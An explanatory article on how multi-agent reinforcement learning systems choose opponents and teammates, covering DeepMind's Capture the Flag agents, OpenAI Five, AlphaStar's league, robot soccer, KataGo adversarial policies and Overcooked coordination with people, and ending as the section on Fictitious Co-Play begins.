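A game gives only one result for 4,500 actions, which is too little feedback to learn from, so agents also need rewards during play. The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, being tagged or seeing a teammate score, and each agent has its own table of rewards for them. The researchers chose only whether each event's reward started out positive or negative. The initial sizes of the rewards were random, and PBT then adjusted them. Reinforcement learning trains each agent to collect its own internal rewards, while PBT favours the agents whose rewards lead to wins. During training,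 the reward for picking up the opposing flag shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled.

It is not entirely clear how far behind an agent had to fall before PBT replaced it. According to the 2018 preprint, the losing agent copied the better one if its estimated chance of winning was below 70%. Taken literally, this would apply even to two equal agents, since each has a 50% chance. The researchers may have meant that the stronger agent had to reach 70%, leaving the weaker one with 30%. According to IEEE Spectrum's report on the version published in Science in 2019, the weaker agent's chance had to be less than 70% as high as the stronger one's, which puts the cut-off at about 41%. In population play, a higher cut-off means more copying and probably less variety among the co-players.

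### A tournament with people

The researchers measured skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess that they extended to teams. If B and R are the sums of the players' ratings in the blue and red teams, then

P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(B − R)/400)).

In an otherwise even game, replacing one blue player with another rated 100 points higher raises the blue team's chance of winning from 50% to 64%. The researchers drew line-ups at random from trained agents, weaker versions of those agents, people, and scripted bots of five skill levels, and estimated the ratings from the resulting games. The bots don't learn, but unlike the agents they can access the full map and the state of the game.

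Forty people with experience of first-person games played in five tournaments of eight players each. Each person played two practice games against bots and then seven games in randomly mixed teams. They did not know which type of agent they were playing with, and they could not talk to each other. To get usable ratings from so few games, the researchers pooled the best-performing fifth of the players as "strong" and the rest as "average".

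Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report in *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's post about the Science version, that the full agent, For The Win (FTW), overtook average human players after about 100,000 training games and strong ones after about 180,000. Its final rating was almost 1,600, on a scale where an agent that acts at random has about 500. Slashdot's *DeepMind's AI Agents Exceed 'Human-Level' Gameplay In Quake III* quotes win probabilities of 74% for all-agent teams, 52% for strong human players and 43% for average ones.

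The gap was widest when two agents played two people on maps new to both sides, with the people capturing an average of 16 fewer flags per game. No human pair beat a pair of FTW agents, but teams of one person and one agent won 5% of their games against agent pairs. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. However, that 5% represents at most 14 wins, since forty people playing seven games each could have produced no more than 280 games with one human player.

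The agents also coped with team sizes they had not trained for, though less well. Techyes' *DeepMind's AI agents exceed 'human-level' gameplay in Quake III* reports that their win probability was 65% in teams of four. One possible reason for the drop is that their cooperation may not extend fully to larger teams, but larger teams also make the map more crowded and give each agent more opponents to watch.

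### Two professionals look for weaknesses

In the tournament, people met the agents for only a few minutes at a time. In a separate study, two professional games testers had many hours to find a way of beating the same pair of FTW agents and could talk to each other freely.

The testers first played on a single, especially complex map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours, they could win consistently by coordinating their flag runs to avoid the agents' preferred routes, which they had identified in exploratory games and mapped. When every game used a new random map, the testers found no reliable strategy. Even after twelve hours of practice, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

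This is a human version of the exploitability test, and the agents failed it on the fixed map. They still had predictable habits after hundreds of thousands of games with changing co-players. One likely reason is that the map changed between training games, so no opponent could learn where the agents tended to go on a particular map and exploit that in the next game.

The 25% result on changing maps is therefore hard to attribute to the agents' training with varied co-players alone. New maps also prevented the testers from using their best method, which was to prepare a route in one game and use it in the next. As with a trained exploiter, the result gives only a lower bound on the agents' exploitability. The testers' success is also easier to overlook than their failure because, as IEEE Spectrum notes, it appeared in a supplementary document and not in the Science paper itself.

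### What the ablations isolate

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Jaderberg and colleagues trained four reduced versions of their agent, in separate series for indoor and outdoor maps. The table lists them from simplest to most complete. The last column gives results from "fetch", a version of the game in which two copies of the same agent collect as many flags as they can without opponents. None of the agents in the table had trained on fetch.

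| Version | Co-players in training | Rewards during play | Learning settings | Memory | Flags in fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, result only | Own copies | None | Not evolved | One recurrent network | not reported |
| Self-play with game points | Own copies | Quake's point system | Not evolved | One recurrent network | 9 |
| Population with game points | Redrawn every game | Quake's point system | Evolved by PBT | One recurrent network | 14 |
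| FTW without two timescales | Redrawn every game | Evolved by PBT | Evolved by PBT | One recurrent network | 23 |
| Full FTW | Redrawn every game | Evolved by PBT | Evolved by PBT | Fast and slow networks, plus external memory | 37 |

Agents trained by self-play with only the final result as a reward learned nothing, and their rating stayed close to that of the random agent. Adding Quake's own points to the reward, such as 6 for capturing a flag and 5 when a teammate captures one, was enough to make self-play work. The two versions differ only in their rewards, so the comparison shows that the agents needed feedback during the game. It doesn't test the choice of co-players, because they were copies of the learner in both versions.

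The step from self-play to population training is the most relevant to re-sampling. Both versions use the same network and the same points, but the population version adds re-sampled co-players, skill-based matchmaking and PBT all at once.

PBT alone could account for much of the improvement. Each of the 30 agents started with a learning rate drawn at random from a 500-fold range, and other settings varied widely too. A population that could discard bad settings would probably outperform a single self-play agent that couldn't, even if the population's members never played each other.

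Jaderberg and colleagues report no experiment that used PBT without re-sampling, or re-sampling without PBT, so the gain from this step can only be attributed to the combination.

The fetch scores suggest that at least part of the gain did not come from coping better with unfamiliar players. A self-play agent paired with its own copy has the same teammate as in training, yet it collected only 9 flags. The population agent collected 14, although it had normally trained with other members of the population. If the self-play agent's main problem had been a convention that worked only with its own copies, it should have done well here. More likely, the population agent was better at navigating and carrying flags, which better learning settings could explain. Re-sampling may still have helped, because practice against more varied opponents could also have made the agent more skilful, but any such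 benefit also appeared with a familiar partner.

The last two steps didn't change how co-players were chosen. Replacing Quake's points with evolved rewards raised the fetch score from 14 to 23, and the new memory system raised it to 37. The population step accounts for only 5 of the 28 flags, or 18%, that separate the full agent from self-play with game points, so the full agent's advantage over self-play clearly doesn't measure what re-sampling adds. The exact share means little, because it depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts, and the fetch task has no opponents.

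### Fast reactions, accurate aim and random maps

The agents' physical advantages in parts of the game further complicate the comparison with humans. At short range, the agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people. They hit on 80% of their attempts, and people on 48%. People had some advantages too, including a sharper picture and finer control. They made 17% of their tags at long range, while the agents made 0.5%.

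To see how much the agents' accuracy and tagging speed mattered, the researchers cancelled some of their successful tags at random, without retraining them. Against mid-level scripted bots, lowering the agents' accuracy from 80% to 40% reduced their win rate from 100% to 90%. Slowing their successful tags to an average of 375 milliseconds had no effect, and at 448 milliseconds they still won 85% of games. These games don't show how the weakened agents would have done against strong human players.

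In a better test, described in the 2019 post, the researchers trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay similar to human reaction times. Intermediate players won 12% of games against these agents, strong players 21% and the exploitability testers 30%. The delayed agents and the people tagged opponents about equally often, but the agents captured, picked up and recovered more flags. Fast reactions therefore can't explain most of the agents' success against people. They are also unlikely to explain the differences between the ablated versions, since all of these had the same view and controls, and any difference in tagging skill came from training.

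The effect of random maps is harder to rule out, because every version trained on them, including the self-play agents. No agent in the study met varied co-players on a fixed map. Varied maps can prevent some of the overfitting that re-sampling is meant to prevent. In the laser-tag experiments, agents that learned together on one map had presumably learned where they would run into each other. An agent can't rely on such a habit if the map changes every game, even if it always plays with copies of itself. Self-play may therefore have produced fewer habits tied to particular places here than it would have on a single map. The testers' results also suggest how much the maps matter, since testers could beat the same two agents on a fixed map but found them hard to beat on changing maps.

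### Skill or teamwork

Re-sampling may have made the agents better players without making them better teammates. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) points out that mixed human and AI teams may succeed in Capture the Flag because of the AI's individual ability. An accurate player that finds the flag quickly will help almost any team, even if it ignores its partner. The paper also argues that competition hides misjudgements about people. If an agent expects everyone to play perfectly, an opponent's mistake helps it, but a teammate's mistake hurts them both.

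The 5% win rate of mixed teams fits this objection well. Suppose that each player contributes a fixed amount of skill, whoever its partner is, as the Elo formula assumes. If a person and an agent beat two agents 5% of the time, the agent must be rated about 510 points above the person. Replacing the other agent with a similar person doubles the gap to about 1,020 points, which gives the human pair a 0.3% chance of winning, or about one win in 360 games. With so few games, we would expect no wins for human pairs and a few for mixed teams, which is what happened. This calculation ignores draws and differences between people. The 5% win rate is therefore not evidence that the agents cooperated, although they may have.

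The high ratings have the same limitation. The agents earned them with randomly drawn teammates, so the ratings show that an agent improves an average team's chances of winning. But because a team's rating is the sum of its players' ratings, it can't show whether two players work unusually well or badly together. Testing that would require comparing each pair's actual results with those predicted from its members' ratings. If a human-agent pair did much worse than predicted, that would suggest a coordination problem that individual skill had partly hidden.

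Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, made a broader objection in The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019). He said the agents were not really collaborating, because they only reacted to events in the game and exchanged no messages. That standard seems too strict, since people in the tournament could not exchange messages either and pick-up football teams often manage with very few. Riedl also said that strategy and coordination in Quake are simple, which is a more serious problem for the study as a test of teamwork. If most sensible ways of playing are compatible, as most routes are in pathfind, then agents can succeed with strangers without having learned anything special about working with them.

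Jaderberg replied with the example of an agent that sometimes waits in the opposing base for the flag to reappear, which makes sense only if it can rely on a teammate to bring the previous flag home. This is good evidence of a division of labour, but Jaderberg and colleagues saw the behaviour only in agents with the two-timescale network. Agents without that network had also trained with new co-players in every game and did not learn to wait, so re-sampling alone was not enough to produce this teamwork.

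The researchers also found a unit in the agents' networks that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag, so the agents keep track of what a teammate is doing at the moment. The analysis covered the state of the game, such as who has which flag and which players are in view, but did not test whether the network also represents how a particular teammate tends to play. Wojciech Czarnecki's statement to The New York Times that the agents can adapt to teammates "with arbitrary skills" goes further than the evidence, since an agent with one good way of playing could get the same results without adapting to anyone.

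In a survey, people who had played with the agents rated them as more collaborative than the human players. This is some evidence that the agents worked well with people, because a teammate who constantly got in the way would be unlikely to get such a rating. But an agent that captured many flags might get it through skill alone.

The agents' style of play also changed as they improved. They often followed their teammates in the middle of training but had mostly stopped by the end, which the 2019 post attributes to a more complementary way of cooperating. The researchers compared how often agents and people engaged in 32 types of behaviour, and found that the agents played most like people after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. After that, the agents kept winning more, in games played mostly with each other, but played less like people. The researchers did not test whether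 the earlier agents made better partners for people after accounting for their lower skill.

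## Re-sampling opponents, strategic cycles and remaining weaknesses

In Capture the Flag, two testers found a way to beat agents that had met new opponents in hundreds of thousands of games. An agent can thus have high average strength, meaning it does well against a given set of opponents, and still be highly exploitable. Pools of past opponents were designed mainly to stop agents from forgetting how to beat players they met earlier in training. Training against these pools often raises average strength, but its effect on exploitability is harder to establish.

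### Going round in circles

Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors agent trains only against the previous version and learns the best response to it. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. The win rate against the previous version would always be 100%, but the fourth version is the same as the first, and every version has the highest possible exploitability.

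Self-play may not make steady progress in a game with strategic cycles, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues warn in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it may chase these cycles indefinitely. In a game without cycles, such as a race that the faster runner always wins, an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones, so self-play makes steady progress.

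Fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, trains each new version against an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, if it starts from a single rock player and keeps the current move whenever two are equally good, it adds 3 paper players, then 6 scissors, 9 rock, 12 paper, and so on. The newest version still cycles through the three moves, but each run makes up a smaller share of the collection. If a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, the best response to a random draw from the first 10 versions averages 0.3 points per game, compared with only 0.07 against the first 166. The mixture approaches one third of each move, which no opponent can exploit.

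This guarantee applies to the mixture, and only in two-player zero-sum games. The newest rock-paper-scissors player still always plays the same move, so it loses every game to an opponent that plays the counter-move. To use the guarantee, a player must draw one of the stored versions at random before each game, or train another policy to imitate their average. Many large systems instead train one network against its earlier versions and then use the latest network. That network can learn to vary its play, so it may be less predictable than the newest rock-paper-scissors player, but the theorem does not imply that it will be hard to exploit.

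### A circle of football teams

Cycles also appear in team games. Liu and colleagues found one in their football study, which drew four players uniformly from 32 agents for every training match. The players are simulated spheres that can accelerate, turn and jump, and a match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

The researchers had no human players or scripted bots to compare their agents with, so they took ten teams from earlier training runs with various methods and played a million matches between them. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against team B, B won or drew 71.1% against team C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Draws count for both sides in these figures, so the margins are narrower than they look.

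Elo ratings don't show this cycle. B had the highest rating of the ten teams, 1084, followed by C with 1069, while A came fifth with 1016. These ratings imply that B should beat A about 60% of the time (the paper gives 62%), but A did better in their matches. No set of ratings could predict all three pairings correctly, because A would have to be rated above B, B above C, and C above A.

Liu and colleagues therefore used Nash averaging, which treats evaluation as a game between two coaches who each secretly choose one of the ten teams to field. Both coaches choose with the probabilities that are hardest to exploit, and those probabilities become the teams' weights in the evaluation. Adding a copy of an existing team does not change the result, although it can change Elo ratings. Only A, B and C received any weight, so the researchers used these three to test all their later agents.

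Agents that used memory to choose their actions seemed to do worse against the three evaluators than agents that did not, even though memory can help an agent recognise its co-players. Both kinds of agent used memory to estimate how well a match was going. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy with memory might overfit to the behaviour of its own population, which a policy without memory cannot do.

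Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and another of their results complicates it. In a tournament between the best teams from five populations, a team whose policies had memory earned the highest Elo rating, although all its opponents came from other populations. Its skill evidently carried over to populations trained in similar ways, but less well to the evaluators, which came from more varied methods. Liu and colleagues conclude that their training population was less diverse than the evaluators. Drawing four players uniformly from 32 did not make up for this lack of diversity.

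The agents learned to play as teams. Passes of more than 10 metres became far more common during training, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance, while the overall rate of passing stayed flat. A separate test gave an agent the ball with two opponents ahead and a teammate to its left or right, and ran 100 attempts for each side. After 5 billion training steps, the agents completed 0 passes to one side and 31 to the other. After 80 billion steps, they completed 76 and 56, respectively.

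But no experiment in the paper isolates the effect of re-sampling, and agents can learn to pass without it. In *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021) trained teams for the same game in three stages. First, an agent learned to score on an empty pitch. Next, another agent learned to beat that agent one against one. Finally, a team of two learned to beat two second-stage agents, which played as if they had no teammate. The opponents in each stage were fixed. The final team passed the ball after just under 40 million interactions with the game, compared with at least 40 billion in the population study.

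Samtani and colleagues acknowledge that their teams' coordination was less explicit. They also used more detailed hand-designed rewards and let the learners reuse the fixed opponents' recorded experience, so the thousandfold saving did not come from the choice of opponents alone. They evaluated their teams against training opponents and each other, so it is unclear how well the teams would do against unfamiliar opponents. They show that an agent can learn teamwork against a single fixed opponent, but training against varied opponents may make that teamwork more robust.

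### Past selves in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 system, played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions, which were included to prevent forgetting. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem "strategy collapse". An agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor needs just a narrow set of strategies, and it may forget how to deal with anything else.

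Each stored version i has a quality score qᵢ, and the chance of drawing it, pᵢ, is proportional to e raised to the power qᵢ. The current network joins the pool after every ten training iterations, with a score equal to the highest already there. If a past version wins its game, its score stays the same. If it loses, the score falls:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ), with η = 0.01,

where N is the number of stored versions. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the fact that some versions play more often than others. If the current agent beats version i in a fraction wᵢ of their games, the expected fall for each draw from the pool is pᵢ × wᵢ × η / (N pᵢ) = η wᵢ / N. The chance of being drawn cancels out. A version that always loses therefore sinks twice as fast as one that loses half the time, and old versions that still cause trouble remain likely opponents.

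OpenAI Five re-sampled only its opponents. Copies of the same network controlled all five heroes on a team, so the agent never practised with an unfamiliar teammate. Berner and colleagues report no comparison between the 80/20 split and pure self-play, and say they settled many details of the system without full ablations. Training also varied the heroes, their starting strength and the items they bought, which may have made the agent more robust, as the random maps did in Capture the Flag.

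In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. Berner and colleagues point out that one such match provides little evidence of how an agent copes with unusual play, so OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before it properly began. Excluding those games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

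The system's average strength was excellent, though it supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. But 29 teams won 42 games between them, so at least one team beat it more than once. A team with a reliable winning plan would barely affect an average over thousands of teams. The public test can therefore show that few people found a weakness in four days, but not how large that weakness was.

### AlphaStar's league

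Vinyals and colleagues developed AlphaStar to play StarCraft II by training twelve agents together for 44 days, including some whose role was to find weaknesses in the others. They regularly added frozen copies of the agents to a shared pool, the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
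| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents, or earlier versions of them when the current ones are too strong | After adding each copy |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | 25% chance after adding a copy |

A reset returns an exploiter to its starting point, a network trained to imitate human games. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. An exploiter only has to expose a weakness, even if it isn't good in general, because the main agents can then practise against its frozen copy.

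With a uniform draw, main agents would get little practice against exploiters. Suppose a main agent beats each of 99 stored players 95% of the time, and one exploiter only 10% of the time. A uniform draw selects the exploiter in 1% of games, so the agent could ignore it and still win 94% of its games. With the (1 − x)² weights described earlier, which favour hard opponents, the exploiter comes up in 77% of games. AlphaStar's main agents used weights of this kind, which push the agent to beat every opponent rather than raise its average win rate. Vinyals and colleagues note that pursuing a high average can lead to policies that are easy to exploit.

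The researchers compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setting with one map, one race and no exploiters. The last column shows each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo against test agents | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | about 70% |
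| All past versions, hardest first | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half latest version, half past versions, hardest first | 1540 | about 70% |

Pure self-play was almost as strong as the mixture by Elo, with a gap that corresponds to a win rate of only about 52% on the paper's scale. But its agents forgot how to beat some of their past versions, so Elo alone doesn't capture most of what the past opponents contributed. Playing all past versions equally prevented this forgetting but slowed progress, because the agent spent many games on opponents it already beat almost every time.

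Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. As a measure of exploitability, Vinyals and colleagues also calculated how well each league would do against the others if each used its best mixture of players. This score rose from 6% to 35% and then 62% with the same additions. However, the calculation compares whole leagues using only existing players, so it could miss a weakness that none of them had learned to exploit. The Elo comparison may also favour the complete league, because the test agents included 40 players from an earlier stage of full league training.

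Human data mattered even more than the exploiters in these experiments. Without it, the agent's Elo was 149, compared with 1540 for the version that used it fully. The human games provided a starting policy and a range of openings to practise. Much of the league's variety may therefore have come from human play, and opponent sampling alone might not have produced it.

The main agents seem to have become harder to exploit. The main exploiters performed less well as training went on, although they were trained specifically to beat the current main agents. The main agents also improved against a held-out set of 17 strategies, such as early flying units. Their progress was fairly steady, with few rock-paper-scissors cycles among them. If a cycle requires each player to beat the next at least 70% of the time, the league had about 3,000,000 cycles that involved an exploiter, but only about 200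 among main agents alone.

Neither the exploiters nor the games against people fully tested how exploitable AlphaStar is. The exploiters had a limited number of steps before each reset. In the games against people, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official online system, but it played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not easily study it. Vinyals and colleagues say games under these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play.

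AlphaStar also played one against one, so its league doesn't show how agents would handle unfamiliar teammates. It is still good evidence that re-sampled opponents can prevent forgetting in a complex game.

### Opponent pools in robot football

Researchers now use opponent pools with physical robots. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained four-legged robots to play soccer with two attackers against one defender. The robots first learned to walk, dribble and kick. A second policy then learned which of these skills to use, choosing five times a second.

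The attackers trained first, against a pool containing a defender that acted at random and one that always walked towards the ball. When their score (wins plus half of draws) reached a set threshold, a frozen copy joined the attackers' pool, and the defender began training against that pool. The two sides kept taking turns. Each simulated game drew its opponent uniformly from the pool, while the two attackers always shared the same policy.

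The attackers learned to pass or run with the ball depending on how the defender reacted. Later, one learned to block the defender's path while the other moved behind it to make a pass. The researchers ran the policies on real robots without further training, and in one game a robot passed to a human teammate, who scored. This is encouraging, but it is only one example of play with an unfamiliar partner.

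The study's robustness figures measure how well the final attackers cope with new starting positions, not new opponents. The attackers won 89.2% of simulated games from their usual starting positions, 81.9% when the defender started from a wider area, and 68.9% when the attackers did. The opponent in all these games was the ball-chasing defender, which had been in the pool from the beginning. Su and colleagues also did not compare training against the pool with training against only the latest defender.

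The training results suggest that success against a pool can be short-lived. In the one-against-one version, the two sides took turns training, each until it reached the 80% threshold against its opponents' pool. These scores are averages over a pool, so they don't prove that the newest policy lost each time, but neither side's success stopped the other from finding better replies.

Other recent systems use past opponents in one-against-one or individual sports. *RoboStriker* (2026) trains humanoid robots to box with neural fictitious self-play, a deep-learning version of fictitious play. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) draws a rival uniformly from a pool in every episode and adds the learner to the pool when its Elo rating is 10 points above the best so far. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%, so a new member may be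 hardly any stronger than the last. The rule also doesn't require it to play differently.

Elsewhere in robot football, the opponents are still often fixed or few. *HARL-A* (2025) includes a match between one four-legged and one wheeled robot, trained in alternating turns. *R2D-RL* (2026), a learning environment for simulated RoboCup football, tests its policies mainly against fixed built-in opponents and leaves self-play and opponent pools to future work. Good results against a fixed opponent measure strength against one style of play.

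### Beating the pool and losing to an exploiter

An agent trained against a pool of many opponents can still be exploitable. If every player in a rock-paper-scissors pool favours rock to some degree, an agent that always plays paper beats each of them on average but loses every game to an opponent that always plays scissors. More practice against the same pool would only reinforce this weakness.

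*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured average strength and exploitability in the same game, using 43 programs from competitions held around 2000. A match has 1,000 rounds, and a player's score is its wins minus its losses. Many of the programs look for patterns in their opponent's past moves, which lets them win more but can make their own play predictable. The table shows each player's average score against the 43 programs and its average loss to the program that does best against it.

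| Player | Average score | Worst loss to any of the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Random, equal chances | 0 | 9 |
| Phasenbott (competition entry) | 232 | 112 |
| Greenberg (winner of the second competition) | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL (trained by the researchers) | 258 | 11 |

The random player can't be exploited in theory, but it also wins nothing on average. Its loss of 9 is just the worst of many noisy results. Phasenbott has one of the highest average scores, yet one of the other programs beats it by 112. Greenberg does well on both average score and worst loss, so strength and safety don't always conflict, but we can't infer one from the other.

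In another experiment, a learner trained against a program drawn at random for each match. It averaged about 220 against programs it had trained with. When it trained on 33 programs and was tested on the other 10, it averaged 120 to 130 across 50 different splits. Re-sampling gave it skills that carried over to new opponents, but its score against familiar ones greatly overstated how well it would do against new ones.

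PopRL adds a second learning agent to the pool, so it plays some training matches against an opponent that is learning to exploit its weaknesses. AlphaStar's exploiters do the same on a larger scale. PopRL's worst loss was only 11, but this was measured against the same 43 programs it had trained against, and fixed programs can miss weaknesses that a trained exploiter would find. When the researchers trained exploiters against each of the 43 programs, the exploiters won 420 points on average, while the best opponent already in the pool won 316. The pool therefore revealed about three quarters of the exploitability that the trained exploiters found.

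The best-known failures of this kind come from Go. KataGo, a superhuman program, learns through self-play and also searches ahead during games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent uses a "cyclic attack", which is named after a ring of stones on the board and is unrelated to strategic cycles.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions that showed the attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that this gradually made KataGo immune to the original adversary. The researchers then trained the adversary against the defended networks for about 1,155 more GPU-days. The further-trained adversary won 47% of 400 games against a defended network that used 4,096 visits per move. Against 100,000 visits, it won 7 of 40 games (17.5%), though with so few games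 the true rate could be between about 9% and 32%.

The defence had therefore worked against one fixed opponent without removing the underlying weakness. However, the adversary needed more computation for each percentage point of win rate than it had against undefended networks. The researchers thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make the computation needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive.

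*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested networks that had received more than twice as much of this training. A new adversary won 91% of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, at 512 visits per move. It exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. This attack loses effectiveness faster than the cyclic one as KataGo searches more. A human expert could reproduce the attacks without a program's help during the game.

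The KataGo results show that beating every known attacker is weak evidence that an agent will beat the next one. Lanctot and colleagues make a similar point about Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, where agents reached human-level win rates but people, and in some cases other programs, could still find strategies that consistently beat them. The KataGo results do not show that a league of opponents that keep learning would fail in the same way, because Go is a two-player game and KataGo's defence used recorded positions instead of such a league.

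## Re-sampling teammates and the pull towards a single convention

OpenAI Five played some of its games against past versions of itself, but its five heroes were always controlled by copies of one network. Re-sampling teammates as well raises a problem that re-sampling opponents doesn't. Agents on the same side get more reward when they can predict one another, so if they all keep learning together, they tend to settle on one way of playing. A new teammate in every game then adds hardly any variety.

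### An opponent's mistake and a teammate's surprise

Carroll and colleagues use two small games to illustrate their argument that competition hides an agent's misjudgements about people. In both games, the AI chooses left or right, and then a person also chooses left or right.

In the competitive game, the AI expects the person to choose the reply that is worst for the AI, so it goes right, expecting 3 points. If the person makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players get the same reward, so the AI expects the person to choose the reply that is best for both and goes left, expecting 8 points. If the person makes a mistake, both players get 1, the worst result in the game.

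The same asymmetry holds more generally. Let J(π, σ) be the AI's expected return when it plays policy π and the other player plays σ. A minimax player in a two-player zero-sum game plans for the lowest return that any opponent could force on it, so for every actual opponent σ,

J(π, σ) ≥ min over σ′ of J(π, σ′).

A player that counts on an ideal teammate plans for the highest return, so for every actual teammate σ,

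J(π, σ) ≤ max over σ′ of J(π, σ′).

A minimax player therefore scores at least what it forecast when it meets an unexpected opponent, while an optimistic player scores at most what it forecast when it meets an unexpected teammate. A cooperative agent doesn't have to be so optimistic. If it knew that the person chose the better reply only half the time, it would value going left at 4.5 points instead of 8, and might prefer to go right. The competitive guarantee holds only for an agent that has found a minimax policy. KataGo had not, so an unusual opponent could beat it.

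### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested the cooperative half of this argument in a simplified version of Overcooked. The two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. There are five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the chefs easily get in each other's way.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts the chefs in separate rooms, each better placed for a different job.
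- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, so the chefs block each other unless they go round it in the same direction.
- Counter Circuit is a larger loop in which the chefs can also pass onions across the middle.
- Forced Coordination gives one chef the onions and plates and the other the pots and serving window, so neither can finish a soup alone.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split the recordings in half, and trained a network on each half to predict what a person would do next. One network was the training partner for a reinforcement learner. The other, the human proxy, stood in for people in tests. Agents trained by self-play or PBT did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the human proxy. The agent trained with the first network did better with the proxy than they did.

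Sixty people then played one game in each kitchen, each person with only one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the PBT agent (p < 0.01). It did best in three kitchens. In the other two kitchens, it did about as well as the better of the other agents.

These figures exclude 41 games that ended early or in which the person did nothing or seemed more interested in testing the agent than in cooking. With those games included, the advantage over PBT remains significant (p < 0.01), but the advantage over self-play falls just short of significance (p = 0.06). The differences were also smaller than with the human proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the proxy could not do.

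Some of those habits were easy to see. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and PBT agents usually went around in the same direction for a given part of the task, and they kept bumping into human partners until the humans gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots, and waited there for a soup while the human was filling the other.

The PBT agents trained with several partners, but their population had only three members, so after a single replacement two of the three would play almost identically. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a larger population would have done.

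### How a live population loses its variety

A larger population can lose its variety too. Suppose many agents play the left/right game, each time with a new random partner, and at first 60% go left and 40% go right. An agent that goes left matches its partner in 60% of games, while one that goes right matches in only 40%, so every learner has a reason to go left. As more agents switch to left, going left produces a match even more often.

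To see how quickly this can happen, suppose that after each round of training, each side's share of agents grows or shrinks in proportion to its average score, which is roughly what happens when copies of better agents replace worse ones. The ratio of left to right starts at 1.5 and squares every round.

| Round | Agents that go left | Average score within the population | Average score with strangers |
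|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69.2% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 83.5% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 96.2% | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

(The last column assumes that half of all strangers go left.)

Training seems to be going very well, judging by the scores within the population. Partners still change before every game, but nearly all agents go left by the third round. A second population that happened to start with 60% going right would converge on right just as fast, and agents from the two populations would then almost never match.

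Convergence also leaves agents almost no reason to pay attention to their partners. Suppose each partner in the ten-round version of the game sticks to one side throughout. With the original mix, an agent that starts on the left and then copies its partner averages 9.6 points, while one that always goes left averages 6. By round 4 of the table, copying earns only about 0.01 points more than always going left.

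Competition often pushes agents away from a single convention, as in rock-paper-scissors, where opponents can exploit a popular move. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues contrast competition with cooperation in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Self-play in a zero-sum game keeps producing new situations because the agent keeps earning rewards for exploiting its opponent, but in a cooperative game, neither player has a reason to explore once they have found an equilibrium. In Capture the Flag, the agents were opponents as well as teammates, which may have helped keep their play varied.

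Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argue that live populations in common-payoff games produce agents "not so different from self-play". They also suspect that Carroll and colleagues' population of three lost its diversity. In their Overcooked experiments, a live population of 32 still did better than self-play, so convergence did not remove all the benefit of using a population. They report no direct measurement of how similar the 32 agents became.

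### Fictitious Co-Play

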